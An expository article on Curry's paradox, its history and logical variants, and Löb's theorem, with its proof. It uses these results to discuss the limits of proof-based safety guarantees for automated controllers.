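# Curry's Paradox, Löb's Theorem and Proof-Based Guarantees of AI Safety

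## What is Curry's paradox, and what does a formal proof guarantee?

Curry's paradox is an argument that appears to prove any claim, true or false, from a single sentence that refers to itself. It is named after the American logician Haskell Curry, who published a version of it in 1942. The sentence has the form "if this sentence is true, then φ", where φ can be any claim, and the argument reaches φ in six short steps, none of which looks wrong. Logicians care about the paradox because a formal system in which the argument works can prove everything, which makes the system useless. It matters for AI safety for the same reason. Some researchers would like an AI system to act, or be approved, only when there is a formal proof that the result is safe, and such a proof is only as reliable as the system of rules behind it. Löb's theorem, a close relative of the paradox, also limits how far such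 a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

### The argument

Let φ be the claim that all numbers are prime, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017). Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then all numbers are prime."

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C describes them: if C is true, then all numbers are prime.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give: all numbers are prime. (Logicians call this step modus ponens: from "if A, then B" and A, infer B.)
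4. Line 3 depended on the supposition in line 1. Without the supposition, what remains is a conditional: if C is true, then all numbers are prime. (This step is conditional proof.)
5. But line 4 is C itself, word for word. So C is true.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give, by modus ponens again: all numbers are prime.

The argument has dropped the supposition by line 4, so line 6 depends on the existence of C, the two rules for "if", and the ordinary idea that a sentence is true when things are as it describes. The argument uses no facts about prime numbers. The philosopher Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), uses "Julius Caesar was a frog" instead, and adds that the argument would be just as bad if it concluded "Julius Caesar was Roman". That sentence is true, but nobody should be able to establish it without historical evidence.

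Compare the much older liar paradox, which starts from "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is true, then it is not true; so it is not true; but this is what it states, so it is true after all. The liar ends in a contradiction, a claim together with its denial, and it needs the word "not" to get there. Somebody who wants to live with the liar can therefore tinker with the rules for "not", or put up with the contradiction and stop it from spreading. Changes to "not" alone do nothing about the six lines above, since no line contains a negation and no line contradicts another. (Which line to give up instead is a matter of dispute; the candidates are the rules for "if" and the principle about truth.)

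### Formal systems and their proofs

The argument above is in English, so one could blame the paradox on the vagueness of ordinary words. Formal systems rule out that explanation. A formal system, or theory, consists of a formal language, some axioms, and mechanical rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. "Mechanical" means that applying a rule takes no judgement, so a computer program can test whether a written proof obeys the rules. Such a program, called a proof checker, compares patterns of symbols and needs no information about what they mean.

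Logicians write T ⊢ φ, read "T proves φ", to mean that a proof of φ exists in the system T. The standard example of a system is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms specify how zero, counting up by one, addition and multiplication behave, and they allow proof by induction. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then induction shows that it holds for every natural number.

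PA is a theory about numbers, but in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that it can also deal with proofs. He gave every symbol, sentence and proof a code number. (Priest points out that this idea is no longer strange, since every computer stores its programs as strings of 0s and 1s.) Under the code, "this list of sentences is a proof of φ" becomes a statement about two numbers, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. For any given list and φ, PA proves that the list is a proof of φ if it is one, and otherwise proves that it is not.

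The claim that φ is provable then becomes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", usually written □φ, or □_T φ when the system must be named. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T made from outside T, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T may prove, refute or leave open. If T proves φ, then T can also prove □φ, because the proof of φ can be checked. But if φ has no proof, T may be unable to prove that it has none, because no single calculation can rule out infinitely many code numbers.

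Gödel's coding also means that for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. So we can't ban self-reference without giving up arithmetic. Curry's argument cannot be carried out in PA because PA cannot express truth for its own sentences. But PA can express provability, and replacing "true" with "provable" in the argument gives Löb's theorem: if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

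### Consistent, sound and trivial

How much a proof in T should make anyone believe a sentence depends on T, and three properties matter. T is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. T is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. For arithmetic, "true" means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. T is *trivial* if it proves every sentence of its language. A sound system is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

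In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, an inconsistent system is also trivial. If T proves "the valve is open", it also proves "the valve is open or all numbers are prime", because an "or" sentence needs only one true half. If T also proves "the valve is not open", it follows that all numbers are prime. The same argument works for any other claim, so T proves everything. Logicians call this principle explosion. Some non-classical logics, called paraconsistent logics, reject it so that a contradiction doesn't imply every claim. The liar needs explosion to get from its contradiction to an arbitrary claim, whereas Curry's argument proves the claim directly.

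A guarantee requires more than consistency, as a standard counterexample shows. In *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), Halbach and Visser use Θ to name the system formed by adding the arithmetical sentence "PA is inconsistent" to the axioms of PA. If PA is consistent, so is Θ. This is because a contradiction in Θ would mean that PA by itself refutes the added axiom, and so proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for a consistent PA.

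A program can check all the proofs of PA one by one and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Θ proves that this program will halt. If PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes, the program runs forever, so Θ proves a falsehood about what a computer will do even though Θ is consistent. Running the program could not reveal the error. For every number n, Θ also proves that the program has not halted by step n, and no finite collection of these results contradicts the claim that it eventually halts.

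Θ is just as unreliable about proofs. It proves that PA contains a contradiction, so it also proves, by explosion inside PA, that every sentence is provable in PA. An engineer who used Θ to check which safety claims have proofs in PA would conclude that all of them do.

The damage has a limit that matters for safety claims. Suppose that T is consistent, includes PA, and proves that a fully specified program never sends the command "open valve A". If the program did send the command at step 5,000, a calculation would show it, T would prove that too, and T would be inconsistent after all. Consistency is therefore enough to trust a proof that something *never* happens in a computation. It is not enough to trust a proof that something *will* happen (the search halts, the alarm sounds, the shutdown routine finishes), which requires T to be sound, at least for claims of that kind.

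### A guarantee that rests on a proof

A proof-based safety guarantee is a formal sentence that states a safety property, together with a proof in some system T that a proof checker has accepted. For example, before a controller in a chemical plant takes an action *a*, it searches for a proof in T of the sentence Safe(*a*), which states that the pressure stays below a certain limit if the controller does *a*. If it finds a proof that the checker accepts, it does *a*; otherwise it leaves the plant alone.

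This protects people only if Safe(*a*) accurately describes the real plant, including its pipes, the checker has no bugs, and T is sound, at least for sentences of the form Safe(*a*). Logic can't ensure that the description is accurate. If T is sound but weak, the controller passes up some safe actions, and the plant loses output. If T is trivial, it proves Safe(*a*) for every *a*, including the action that bursts the tank, and the checker accepts the proof. An audit of the checker's code would find no error, because each line of the proof does follow from the rules.

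People who trust the controller infer Safe(*a*) from "T proves Safe(*a*)". This inference relies on an instance of the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". If T is sound, all of these sentences are true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove such a sentence only if it can also prove φ.

### How logicians found the paradox

Two of the best logicians of the twentieth century each built a trivial system without realizing it. In the early 1930s Alonzo Church at Princeton and Curry at Pennsylvania State College were both working on systems that took functions, rather than sets, as the basis of logic and perhaps of all mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, Curry learned in a 1934 letter from J. Barkley Rosser that Rosser and Stephen Kleene, both students of Church, had proved both systems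 inconsistent. Kleene and Rosser (1935) published the proof the following year in *The inconsistency of certain formal logics*. It reconstructs Richard's paradox, an older puzzle about numbers that one can define in words, inside the two systems.

Church and his students gave up on a logic for all of mathematics and kept only the part that dealt with functions, the lambda calculus, which later became a model for programming languages. Curry had always thought that some of his proposals might turn out inconsistent, and he spent several years working out what had gone wrong. The resulting paper, *The Inconsistency of Certain Formal Logics* (Curry, 1942), takes its title from Kleene and Rosser's paper and reaches the same result by a much shorter argument from weaker assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox* point out that by "inconsistency" he meant triviality.

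The trouble came from a feature that both men had wanted. In their systems, every function that can be defined using a variable has a name, including functions that apply to themselves. Curry wanted to keep this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry’s Paradox* reports that he even counted the paradoxical expressions as an advantage, because they let one represent and analyse the paradox inside the system. He avoided the paradox by denying that the troublesome expression stands for a proposition, so that the rules of logic do not apply to it. But he could not always tell which systems were consistent. In 1954 he spent more than four months trying to prove the consistency of another of his systems, an early theory of types (labels that fix the kinds of input and output a function has), and soon afterwards he proved it inconsistent.

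The name "Curry's paradox" seems to come from Frederic Fitch, whose textbook of 1952 also gave a version for sets. Consider the set *c* of all things that are members of themselves only if all numbers are prime. If every condition defines a set, then *c* is a member of *c* just in case the following holds: if *c* is a member of *c*, then all numbers are prime. From there the six lines run as before. Truth does not come into it, so a system with no word for "true" can still fall to the paradox. (Medieval logicians already knew arguments of the same family.)

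The version with a truth sentence, as in the six lines above, appeared in 1955 in separate papers by Peter Geach and Martin Löb. Geach concluded that anyone who wanted to keep the naive view of truth or of sets would have to change the rules for "if", because "a queer sort of negation" would not be enough. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, does not mention Curry and reached the paradox through a question about provability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general statement that is now Löb's theorem. The same referee noticed that the method of proof, with "true" in place of "provable", gives a paradox in everyday language. Löb added this at the end of his paper and remarked that the derivation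 does not use the word "not", so it can test systems that have no symbol for negation.

Löb's paper leaves the referee anonymous. Albert Visser later asked the logician Georg Kreisel who the referee was, and Kreisel answered that of course it must have been Henkin. Visser then asked Henkin, who confirmed it.

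## Which reasoning steps does the paradox need, and can any be given up?

Curry's six-line argument relies on a peculiar sentence, a principle about truth and a few rules for "if". To find out which of these a formal system could do without, logicians have restated the argument so that each appears separately. In the restatement, "A ⊢ B" means that B follows from the assumption A in the theory T, "⊢ B" is short for "T ⊢ B", and "A → B" is short for "if A, then B".

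### Building a Curry sentence

In this setting, a Curry sentence for φ is a sentence κ that can be swapped with κ → φ without changing what follows from what. Two very natural theories have many such sentences, though a theory does not have them automatically.

A naive theory of truth treats every sentence A as interchangeable with the sentence True(A). We can construct a sentence ξ that is identical with True(ξ) → φ, either by naming a sentence and using the name inside it, as with C, or by Gödel's coding. Since True(ξ) is interchangeable with ξ, it is interchangeable with True(ξ) → φ. True(ξ) is therefore a Curry sentence for φ.

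In naive set theory, every condition defines a set, so we can also get a Curry sentence from Fitch's set *c*, the set of all x such that x ∈ x → φ (where "∈" means "is a member of"). The sentence *c* ∈ *c* is interchangeable with *c* ∈ *c* → φ. The self-reference comes from applying a condition to the set it defines, so we don't have to name a sentence. Curry's own constructions worked similarly, with properties in place of sets.

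A single Curry sentence for an absurd claim ⊥, from which everything else follows, is enough to put the theory in danger.

### The Curry-Paradox Lemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its revision of June 2026, puts the core of the paradox into a lemma close to one in Curry's 1942 paper. Suppose that T has a Curry sentence κ for φ and obeys three principles:

- identity: A ⊢ A;
- contraction: if A ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ A → B;
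- modus ponens: if ⊢ A → B and ⊢ A, then ⊢ B.

Then T proves φ. The proof has five lines.

- (a) κ ⊢ κ, by identity.
- (b) κ ⊢ κ → φ. This is (a) with κ → φ in place of κ on the right.
- (c) ⊢ κ → φ, by contraction from (b).
- (d) ⊢ κ. This is (c) with κ in place of κ → φ.
- (e) ⊢ φ, by modus ponens from (c) and (d).

Hardly anyone questions identity. If a non-trivial theory keeps it and has a Curry sentence for ⊥, then either contraction or modus ponens must fail in that theory.

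Contraction is hard to give up, even though it is unfamiliar, because it follows from two rules that everybody uses. The first is conditional proof, which lets us infer ⊢ A → B from A ⊢ B. The second is modus ponens under an assumption, which lets us infer G ⊢ B from G ⊢ A → B and G ⊢ A. Now suppose that A ⊢ A → B. Since A ⊢ A by identity, modus ponens under the assumption A gives A ⊢ B. Conditional proof then gives ⊢ A → B, the same conclusion that contraction lets us draw from A ⊢ A → B.

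That derivation uses A twice, once to obtain the conditional A → B and once as the "if" part needed to derive B from that conditional. Line 3 of the informal argument likewise uses the supposition "C is true" twice, once through line 2 and once directly, and line 4 then cancels the supposition as if it had been used once. Logicians therefore also state contraction without an arrow, as the rule that if B follows from A taken twice, then B follows from A taken once. They call this *structural* contraction because it concerns how assumptions are counted, not the meaning of any particular word.

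Other sets of principles produce the paradox too. Bimbó (2006) reviews several from the literature in *Curry-Type Paradoxes* and adds three new paradoxes of the same family. The lemma also holds without full interchangeability, provided that κ ⊢ κ → φ and that T proves κ whenever it proves κ → φ.

These weaker conditions also allow a version of the paradox about proof instead of truth. Let K(A) mean that somebody could prove A, in the informal sense of "prove". Two rules seem right: A follows from K(A), since nobody can prove a falsehood, and whenever the theory proves A, it also proves K(A). Take a sentence γ that is identical to K(γ) → φ. By the first rule, K(γ) → φ follows from K(γ). By the second, if the theory proves K(γ) → φ, which is γ, then it proves K(γ). So K(γ) meets both conditions, and the theory proves φ. This is a version of the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and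 Richard Montague, and separately John Myhill, published in 1960.

### Why changing "not" is not enough

Arthur Prior observed in 1955 that Russell's paradox uses only those properties of "not" that "not" shares with "if". (Russell's paradox is that the set *r* of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not.) His point can be stated exactly as a generalised lemma. Let ⊙ be any operation that turns a sentence A into a sentence ⊙A, and suppose that some sentence μ is interchangeable with ⊙μ. Suppose also that two conditions hold: if ⊢ A and ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ φ; and if A ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ ⊙A. Then T proves φ. The proof is the same five lines as before, with μ in place of κ and ⊙μ in place of κ → φ.

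The table shows what the lemma amounts to for the two choices of ⊙ that matter.

| In the generalised lemma | If ⊙A is "A → φ" | If ⊙A is "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| μ, interchangeable with ⊙μ | a Curry sentence | a liar sentence, or *r* ∈ *r* |
| if ⊢ A and ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ φ | modus ponens | explosion |
| if A ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ ⊙A | contraction | reductio: a claim that implies its own denial is false |

Two laws of negation are missing from the right-hand column: the law that every sentence is either true or false ("A or not A"), and the law that lets us infer A from "not not A". Intuitionistic logic, which many constructive mathematicians prefer, drops both. But it keeps explosion and reductio, so it doesn't block the liar paradox, let alone Curry's.

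Paraconsistent logics can tolerate the liar's contradiction because they reject explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. But Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that a class of these logics still has a conditional that obeys contraction and modus ponens. In a theory based on such a logic, the Curry sentence makes every sentence provable.

In 1954, Moh Shaw-Kwei showed that Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic can handle the liar and the ordinary Curry sentence but not a variant of the Curry sentence. The logic gives each sentence the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½ (neither). If A has the value a, "not A" has the value 1 − a, so a liar sentence can have the value ½ without contradiction. If B has the value b, A → B has the value 1 when a is at most b, and 1 − a + b otherwise. If φ is absurd and has the value 0, an ordinary Curry sentence must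 have a value equal to 1 minus itself, so ½ works again. But if we define a new conditional A ⇒ B as A → (A → B), no value works for a sentence κ interchangeable with κ ⇒ φ. If κ has the value 1, κ ⇒ φ has the value 0. If κ has the value ½, κ → φ also has the value ½, so κ ⇒ φ has the value 1. If κ has the value 0, κ ⇒ φ has the value 1. The new conditional obeys contraction and modus ponens, so the lemma applies to it. With four values, the construction needs three arrows instead of two, and a similar construction works for any finite number of values.

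There is one exception. Beall and Murzi (2011) point out in *Two flavors of Curry's paradox* that when "if A, then B" is just shorthand for "not A or B", the Curry sentence is a version of the liar sentence ("either this sentence is untrue or all numbers are prime"), and a new theory of negation can deal with it. But that theory then changes "if" too. In a paraconsistent logic where A and "not A" can hold together, "not A or B" can hold because "not A" does, so one can no longer infer B from it and A, which means modus ponens fails.

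### Keeping the logic and restricting truth or sets

Anyone who keeps classical logic has to accept the lemma, and so has to keep Curry sentences out of the theory. Alfred Tarski did this for truth by splitting the language into levels. Sentences of level 0 don't contain the word "true". The predicate "true₁" belongs to level 1 and applies only to sentences of level 0, "true₂" applies to sentences of levels 0 and 1, and so on. The sentence C would need a truth predicate that applies to C itself, and no level has one. Later theories, such as the revision theory of Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap and the contextualist theories of Tyler Burge and others, work differently but also restrict the principle that A and True(A) are interchangeable. The informal argument then fails at the step from "C is true" to what C states (line 2) or at the step back (line 5).

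The drawback is that "true" is no longer a single word but many, one for each level. Someone who says that most of what the minister said was true can't assign a level to that claim without knowing at what levels the minister used the word. Saul Kripke raised difficulties of this kind in 1975, and few philosophers now think the levels describe how people really talk.

The repair for sets is easier to accept. Standard set theory lets a condition pick out members only from a set that already exists. Let D be any set, and let *d* be the set of those members x of D for which x ∈ x → φ. Suppose *d* ∈ *d*. Then *d* meets the condition, so *d* ∈ *d* → φ, and φ follows. This proves *d* ∈ *d* → φ without the supposition. The old argument then concluded that *d* ∈ *d*, but this now also requires *d* to be a member of D, which has not been shown. The argument therefore proves only that if *d* is a member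 of D, then φ. When φ is false, it follows that *d* is not a member of D. Since D was arbitrary, the reasoning that made naive set theory trivial still works in standard set theory, where it proves that no set contains everything.

### Changing the rules for "if"

Some philosophers think that people have a single word "true" that applies to every sentence they can utter, including C, and that a theory of truth should respect this. These philosophers have to look for the fault in the rules of inference. Moh proposed giving up contraction in 1954, Geach and Prior cited him with approval, and most people who change the logic have followed him. But contraction follows from conditional proof and modus ponens under an assumption, so they also have to give up one of those.

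Elia Zardini, in 2011, chose to keep count of assumptions, as John Slaney had done before him. On this approach modus ponens is fine as long as one adds up what one has used. If A → B rests on the supposition that C is true, and A rests on the same supposition, then B rests on two copies of it. Line 3 of the informal argument therefore fails, because it claims to need only one. (With two copies, the most that conditional proof delivers is "if C is true, then if C is true, then all numbers are prime", and nobody need worry about that.)

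Zardini and others distinguish two meanings of "and" to answer the objection that supposing A twice is supposing "A and A", which is just A. On the first meaning, "A and A" is stronger than A, much as two coins buy more than one. On the second, "A and A" is the same as A, but its two halves can't be used together in a single step of modus ponens. If a single "and" made "A and A" the same as A and also let its halves be used together, the full form of modus ponens would return, and contraction with it.

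Beall and Murzi are sympathetic to dropping structural contraction, but they raise a worry about it. To assume A is to reason about a situation in which A is true, and it shouldn't matter how often one uses the same fact. Slaney's answer was to think of premises as resources for proofs instead of descriptions of situations, since a resource can run out. That makes sense of restricting reuse, but it needs an account of validity as something other than the preservation of truth, and Beall and Murzi knew of little work in that direction. Dropping contraction also affects mathematics, because it blocks a proof of Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A logician who rejects contraction but wants to keep the theorem must explain why reusing an assumption is safe in that proof but not in Curry's argument. Dropping contraction also may not be enough. Porter (2023), in *Three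 Essays on Substructural Approaches to Semantic Paradoxes*, constructs versions of several paradoxes with infinitely many premises, which approaches of this kind do not solve.

Hartry Field finds the idea of dropping structural contraction hard to understand, and says that we can keep naive truth without dropping it. In his 2008 book he keeps modus ponens under an assumption and rejects conditional proof; JC Beall did the same in 2009, and Daniel Nolan in 2016. All three accept that "all numbers are prime" follows from "C is true", but reject line 4, which turns this into a conditional. Beall and Nolan use impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not have been, to explain how B can follow from A while "if A, then B" fails. B follows from A if B is true at every *possible* world where A is true. But the truth of a conditional also depends on impossible worlds, and at some of these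 A may be true and B untrue.

Such a theory can't also contain the platitude that valid arguments preserve truth, meaning that if the argument from A to B is valid, then if A is true, B is true. The argument from "A and (A → B)" to B is valid by modus ponens, so the platitude gives "if A and (A → B), then B". Putting κ for A and φ for B gives "if κ and (κ → φ), then φ". Since κ → φ is interchangeable with κ, this comes to "if κ and κ, then φ", or κ → φ, which is κ again. Modus ponens then gives φ. Field and Beall have both concluded that one must not assert the platitude. They don't regard this as a defect, because on their view "true" is only a device for endorsing sentences and has no part in explaining what makes an argument valid. But someone who wants a proof because valid steps lead from truths to truths would have to stop asserting that they do.

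We can keep contraction if we give up modus ponens. Laura Goodship suggested this in 1996, and Beall changed his mind and defended a version in 2015. The argument then works through line 5, so T proves both κ → φ and κ, but line 6 fails because it doesn't follow that T proves φ. In Beall's version, the conditional is too weak for φ to follow from κ. In 2013, David Ripley accepted that φ follows from κ but rejected transitivity, the principle that if ⊢ A and B follows from A, then ⊢ B. Most people would not even think of this as a rule.

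In Ripley's defence, "B follows from A" means that it is incoherent to accept A and reject B, and "T proves A" means that it is incoherent to reject A. Even if T proves A and B follows from A, one can then coherently reject B if one doesn't accept A, because being barred from rejecting A doesn't oblige one to accept it. This is consistent and rather ingenious. But mathematicians prove a lemma and then use it, and engineers prove that a valve is closed and then infer that the tank is safe. In Ripley's theory, this kind of reasoning needs special justification, at least where truth and self-reference are involved.

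### A paradox about validity

Graham Priest has argued that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. If paradoxes are of the same kind whenever the generalised lemma covers them, this rules out fewer solutions than one might hope. Field and Zardini can say that contraction and reductio fail together, and Ripley can say that modus ponens and explosion do. Priest rejects explosion for "not" and contraction for "if", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as unobjectionable too. The demand for uniformity has more force when the second paradox is about validity.

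Suppose a theory has a predicate Val(A, B) for "the argument from A to B is valid". Two rules seem to be part of the meaning of "valid". *Validity proof* lets one assert Val(A, B) after deriving B from A. *Validity detachment* lets one infer B from A and Val(A, B). Let V be a sentence interchangeable with Val(V, ⊥), so that V means "the argument from this sentence to absurdity is valid". Beall and Murzi (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2013) reason as follows.

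1. Suppose V.
2. Then Val(V, ⊥), since that is what V amounts to.
3. So ⊥, by validity detachment from lines 1 and 2.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive ⊥ from V. So Val(V, ⊥), by validity proof, without the supposition.
5. So V.
6. So ⊥, by validity detachment from lines 4 and 5.

The lines match those of the original argument one for one. Bruno Whittle and Lionel Shapiro had each noted this paradox earlier, in footnotes. A version that goes back to the medieval author known as Pseudo-Scotus is easier to remember: "This argument is valid. Therefore, 1 + 1 = 3."

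The validity version is a problem for those who solved the original paradox by rejecting conditional proof at line 4 or modus ponens at line 6. Field's 2008 theory and Beall's 2009 theory lack conditional proof, and the matching move here is to reject validity proof. But it is hard to see how Val could express validity if one may derive B from A and still not assert that the argument is valid. Those who gave up modus ponens would have to reject validity detachment, but a valid argument with a true premise that does not yield its conclusion is hardly an argument. Zardini's solution carries over because line 3 still uses the supposition twice, and Ripley's does because line 6 still relies on transitivity. Beall and Murzi conclude that someone who already rejects contraction for "if" would most naturally treat both paradoxes by rejecting structural contraction, though they stop short of endorsing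 this. Murzi and Rossi say outright in *Naïve Validity* that they don't advocate a substructural logic, meaning one that gives up contraction, transitivity or another structural rule.

Shapiro and Field have also given a variant that doesn't use validity proof and is harder for Ripley to answer. Lines 1 to 3 show that ⊥ follows from V. This is what V states, so V is true. An absurdity then follows from a true sentence, which is already a problem without line 6.

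Not everyone accepts that validity must be treated the same way as truth. Whittle thinks that theories of validity need levels like Tarski's even if theories of truth don't, and he counts this against non-classical theories, whose main appeal was that they avoided levels. Field (2017), in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, argues that dealing with V doesn't require a substructural logic. In his earlier book he had compared such sentences to Gödel's, which are odd but harmless. Beall and Murzi reply that it is awkward to let V discredit the rules for validity when C did not discredit the principle about truth. This is a good objection to Field, who wants to keep that principle unrestricted, but not to Tarski, who had already restricted it.

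The substructural solutions also have a problem. According to Porter (2020), in *A Metainferential Hierarchy of Validity Curry Paradoxes*, the argument about V uses no logical connectives, only the rules for Val, contraction and a form of transitivity called Cut. Contraction and Cut are structural rules that lead from the validity of some inferences to the validity of another, and logicians call such steps metainferences. Metainferences can themselves be valid or invalid, so we can introduce a predicate, Val₁, for their validity. Porter shows that the paradox comes back for Val₁, then for a predicate Val₂ for the steps that lead from metainferences to metainferences, and so on without end. None of the solutions described so far resolves the version for Val₁, including those that drop contraction or transitivity for ordinary inferences. One can drop the corresponding rule at every level, but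 Porter argues that the resulting logic can no longer do everything that people need a logic for.

Barrio and Bezerra (2024), in *The logics of a universal language*, are more hopeful. They build a theory on an infinite hierarchy of logics of the same general kind as Ripley's, which they call the Buenos Aires plan. They claim that the theory keeps the naive notions of truth and validity and all classically valid inferences. However, the theory is not closed under its own logical principles, so applying a valid principle to things it proves can lead to something it doesn't prove. This raises the question of how to reason with the theory, and Barrio and Bezerra answer that a "local" notion of validity shows how to draw inferences. Federico Pailos continued the discussion in 2025, and it is now partly about what counts as treating the different levels uniformly.

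Validity can be defined precisely in arithmetic, and the paradox then goes away, though how depends on the definition. *On Adding a Validity Predicate to PA* (2011), a note on the logic blog M-Phi that responds to Beall and Murzi's manuscript, considers derivations that use ordinary first-order logic and no axioms of arithmetic. PA can express Val(A, B) if it means that such a derivation leads from A to B, and the resulting theory of validity is consistent if PA is. Validity detachment holds, but validity proof now covers only derivations by pure logic. Line 2 above used a fact of arithmetic, that V is equivalent to Val(V, ⊥), so line 4 does not follow. Lines 1 to 3 are still correct, and they refute V.

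Now let Val(A, B) mean instead that PA, with all its axioms, proves A → B. Validity proof then holds, because PA can check its own proofs. V becomes equivalent to "PA refutes this sentence", the kind of sentence Field had in mind. If PA refuted V, it could also prove that it had done so, which would amount to proving V, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, V is false and PA cannot refute it. Validity detachment fails. To infer B from A and "PA proves A → B", PA would need the sentence "if PA proves A → B, then A → B". That is an instance of the soundness schema, and a consistent PA does not prove every instance.

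## How does Löb's theorem follow from the same argument?

Löb's theorem settles exactly which instances of the soundness schema a system can prove. Löb reached it through Henkin's question about a sentence that expresses its own provability. From here on, T is PA or a system that extends PA with axioms a program can list, "↔" means "if and only if", and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

### Henkin's question

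Gödel's 1931 incompleteness proof uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G is not provable in T". If T proved G, that proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which is what G means, so G is true.

Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, H, which T proves equivalent to "H is provable in T". Here the same reasoning gets nowhere. If T proves H, then H is true. If T doesn't prove H, then H is false. Neither case looks contradictory. ("This sentence is true" leaves us stuck in the same way.)

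Kreisel answered in 1953 that it depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. He required only that T prove P(n) exactly when n is the code number of a theorem of T. Halbach and Visser explain that some odd formulas meet this condition, and Henkin suggested simple examples. One can construct a sentence with code number q that reads "q = q, or the sentence with code number q is provable". T proves it, because T proves q = q. The formula "x = q, or x is provable" then meets Kreisel's condition, since the only sentence it adds to the provable ones is already a theorem. Under this formula, sentence number q expresses its own provability, and it is a theorem. The formula "x ≠ q, and x is provable", with a suitable new q, also meets the condition, but T refutes the sentence that expresses its own provability under this formula.

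In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable, or identical with q" is a different claim from "provable", even if both apply to the same sentences. That seems right, but it leaves open what a formula must be like to express provability. Löb found that he didn't need to know this, because he could derive the answer from some properties alone that every reasonable formula for provability has. A few formulas that have nothing to do with provability, such as x = x, also have these properties, but the answer holds for them too.

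### How a sentence can be about itself

The sentences G and H exist because of the *diagonal lemma*, which states that for every arithmetical formula F(x), there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ F(b), where b is the code number of B. The earlier sections relied on this lemma without showing how to find B. Here we need B to be the Löb sentence for a given φ, which Löb constructs as follows.

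Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the expression that we get by taking expression number m and writing the number n wherever it has the variable x. This is a mechanical operation on symbols, so arithmetic can define it. Now take the formula "if the sentence with code number sub(x, x) is provable, then φ", and let k be its code number. Write k for x in it, and call the result L:

L: if the sentence with code number sub(k, k) is provable, then φ.

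We made L by substituting k for x in expression number k, so the code number of L is sub(k, k). L therefore mentions itself. T can carry out this calculation too, so T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The same construction works for any other formula F(x).

### The three derivability conditions

Löb used five conditions, four of which he took from a textbook that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939. Three are enough:

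- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable, as the first section explained.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that modus ponens leads from provable sentences to provable sentences. To get a proof of ψ, write down the proof of φ → ψ, then the proof of φ, and add ψ as the last line.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

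D3 resembles D1 but is harder to establish. D1 concerns an actual proof of φ, which can be checked in T. For D3, T has to prove in general that if there were a proof of φ, the check would succeed, even though there may be no such proof. Löb added this condition, deriving it from the facts that □φ has the form "there is a number x for which a certain calculation gives 0" and that T can prove, of any such calculation, that if it gives 0, then T proves that it does.

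The conditions also resolve Kreisel's "it depends", because his formula with the refutable sentence, "x ≠ q, and x is provable", violates D2. The formula excludes q, but q can follow by modus ponens from sentences that the formula allows.

### The proof

Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let L be the Löb sentence for φ.

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
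2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by D2 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
7. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 7 and the hypothesis □φ → φ.
9. T ⊢ L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. T ⊢ □L, by D1 from line 9.
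11. T ⊢ φ, by modus ponens from lines 8 and 10.

Löb's own account of the idea is easier to remember. A proof of L would give us a proof of φ, because L gives □L → φ, the existence of the proof gives □L, and φ follows by modus ponens. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable", which is line 7. Combined with the hypothesis, this gives "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L and, by the first step, also proves φ.

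Here is the proof beside the truth version of Curry's argument, where C is the sentence "if C is true, then φ".

| Curry's argument, with "true" | Löb's proof, with "provable" |
|---|---|
| Suppose that C is true. | Suppose □L. |
| Then if C is true, φ. | Then □(□L → φ) (line 3). |
| So φ. | So □φ (lines 4 to 7). |
| (no counterpart) | So φ, by the hypothesis about φ (line 8). |
| Without the supposition: if C is true, then φ. | Without the supposition: □L → φ (line 8). |
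| This is C, so C is true. | This is equivalent to L, so L, and therefore □L (lines 9 and 10). |
| So φ. | So φ (line 11). |

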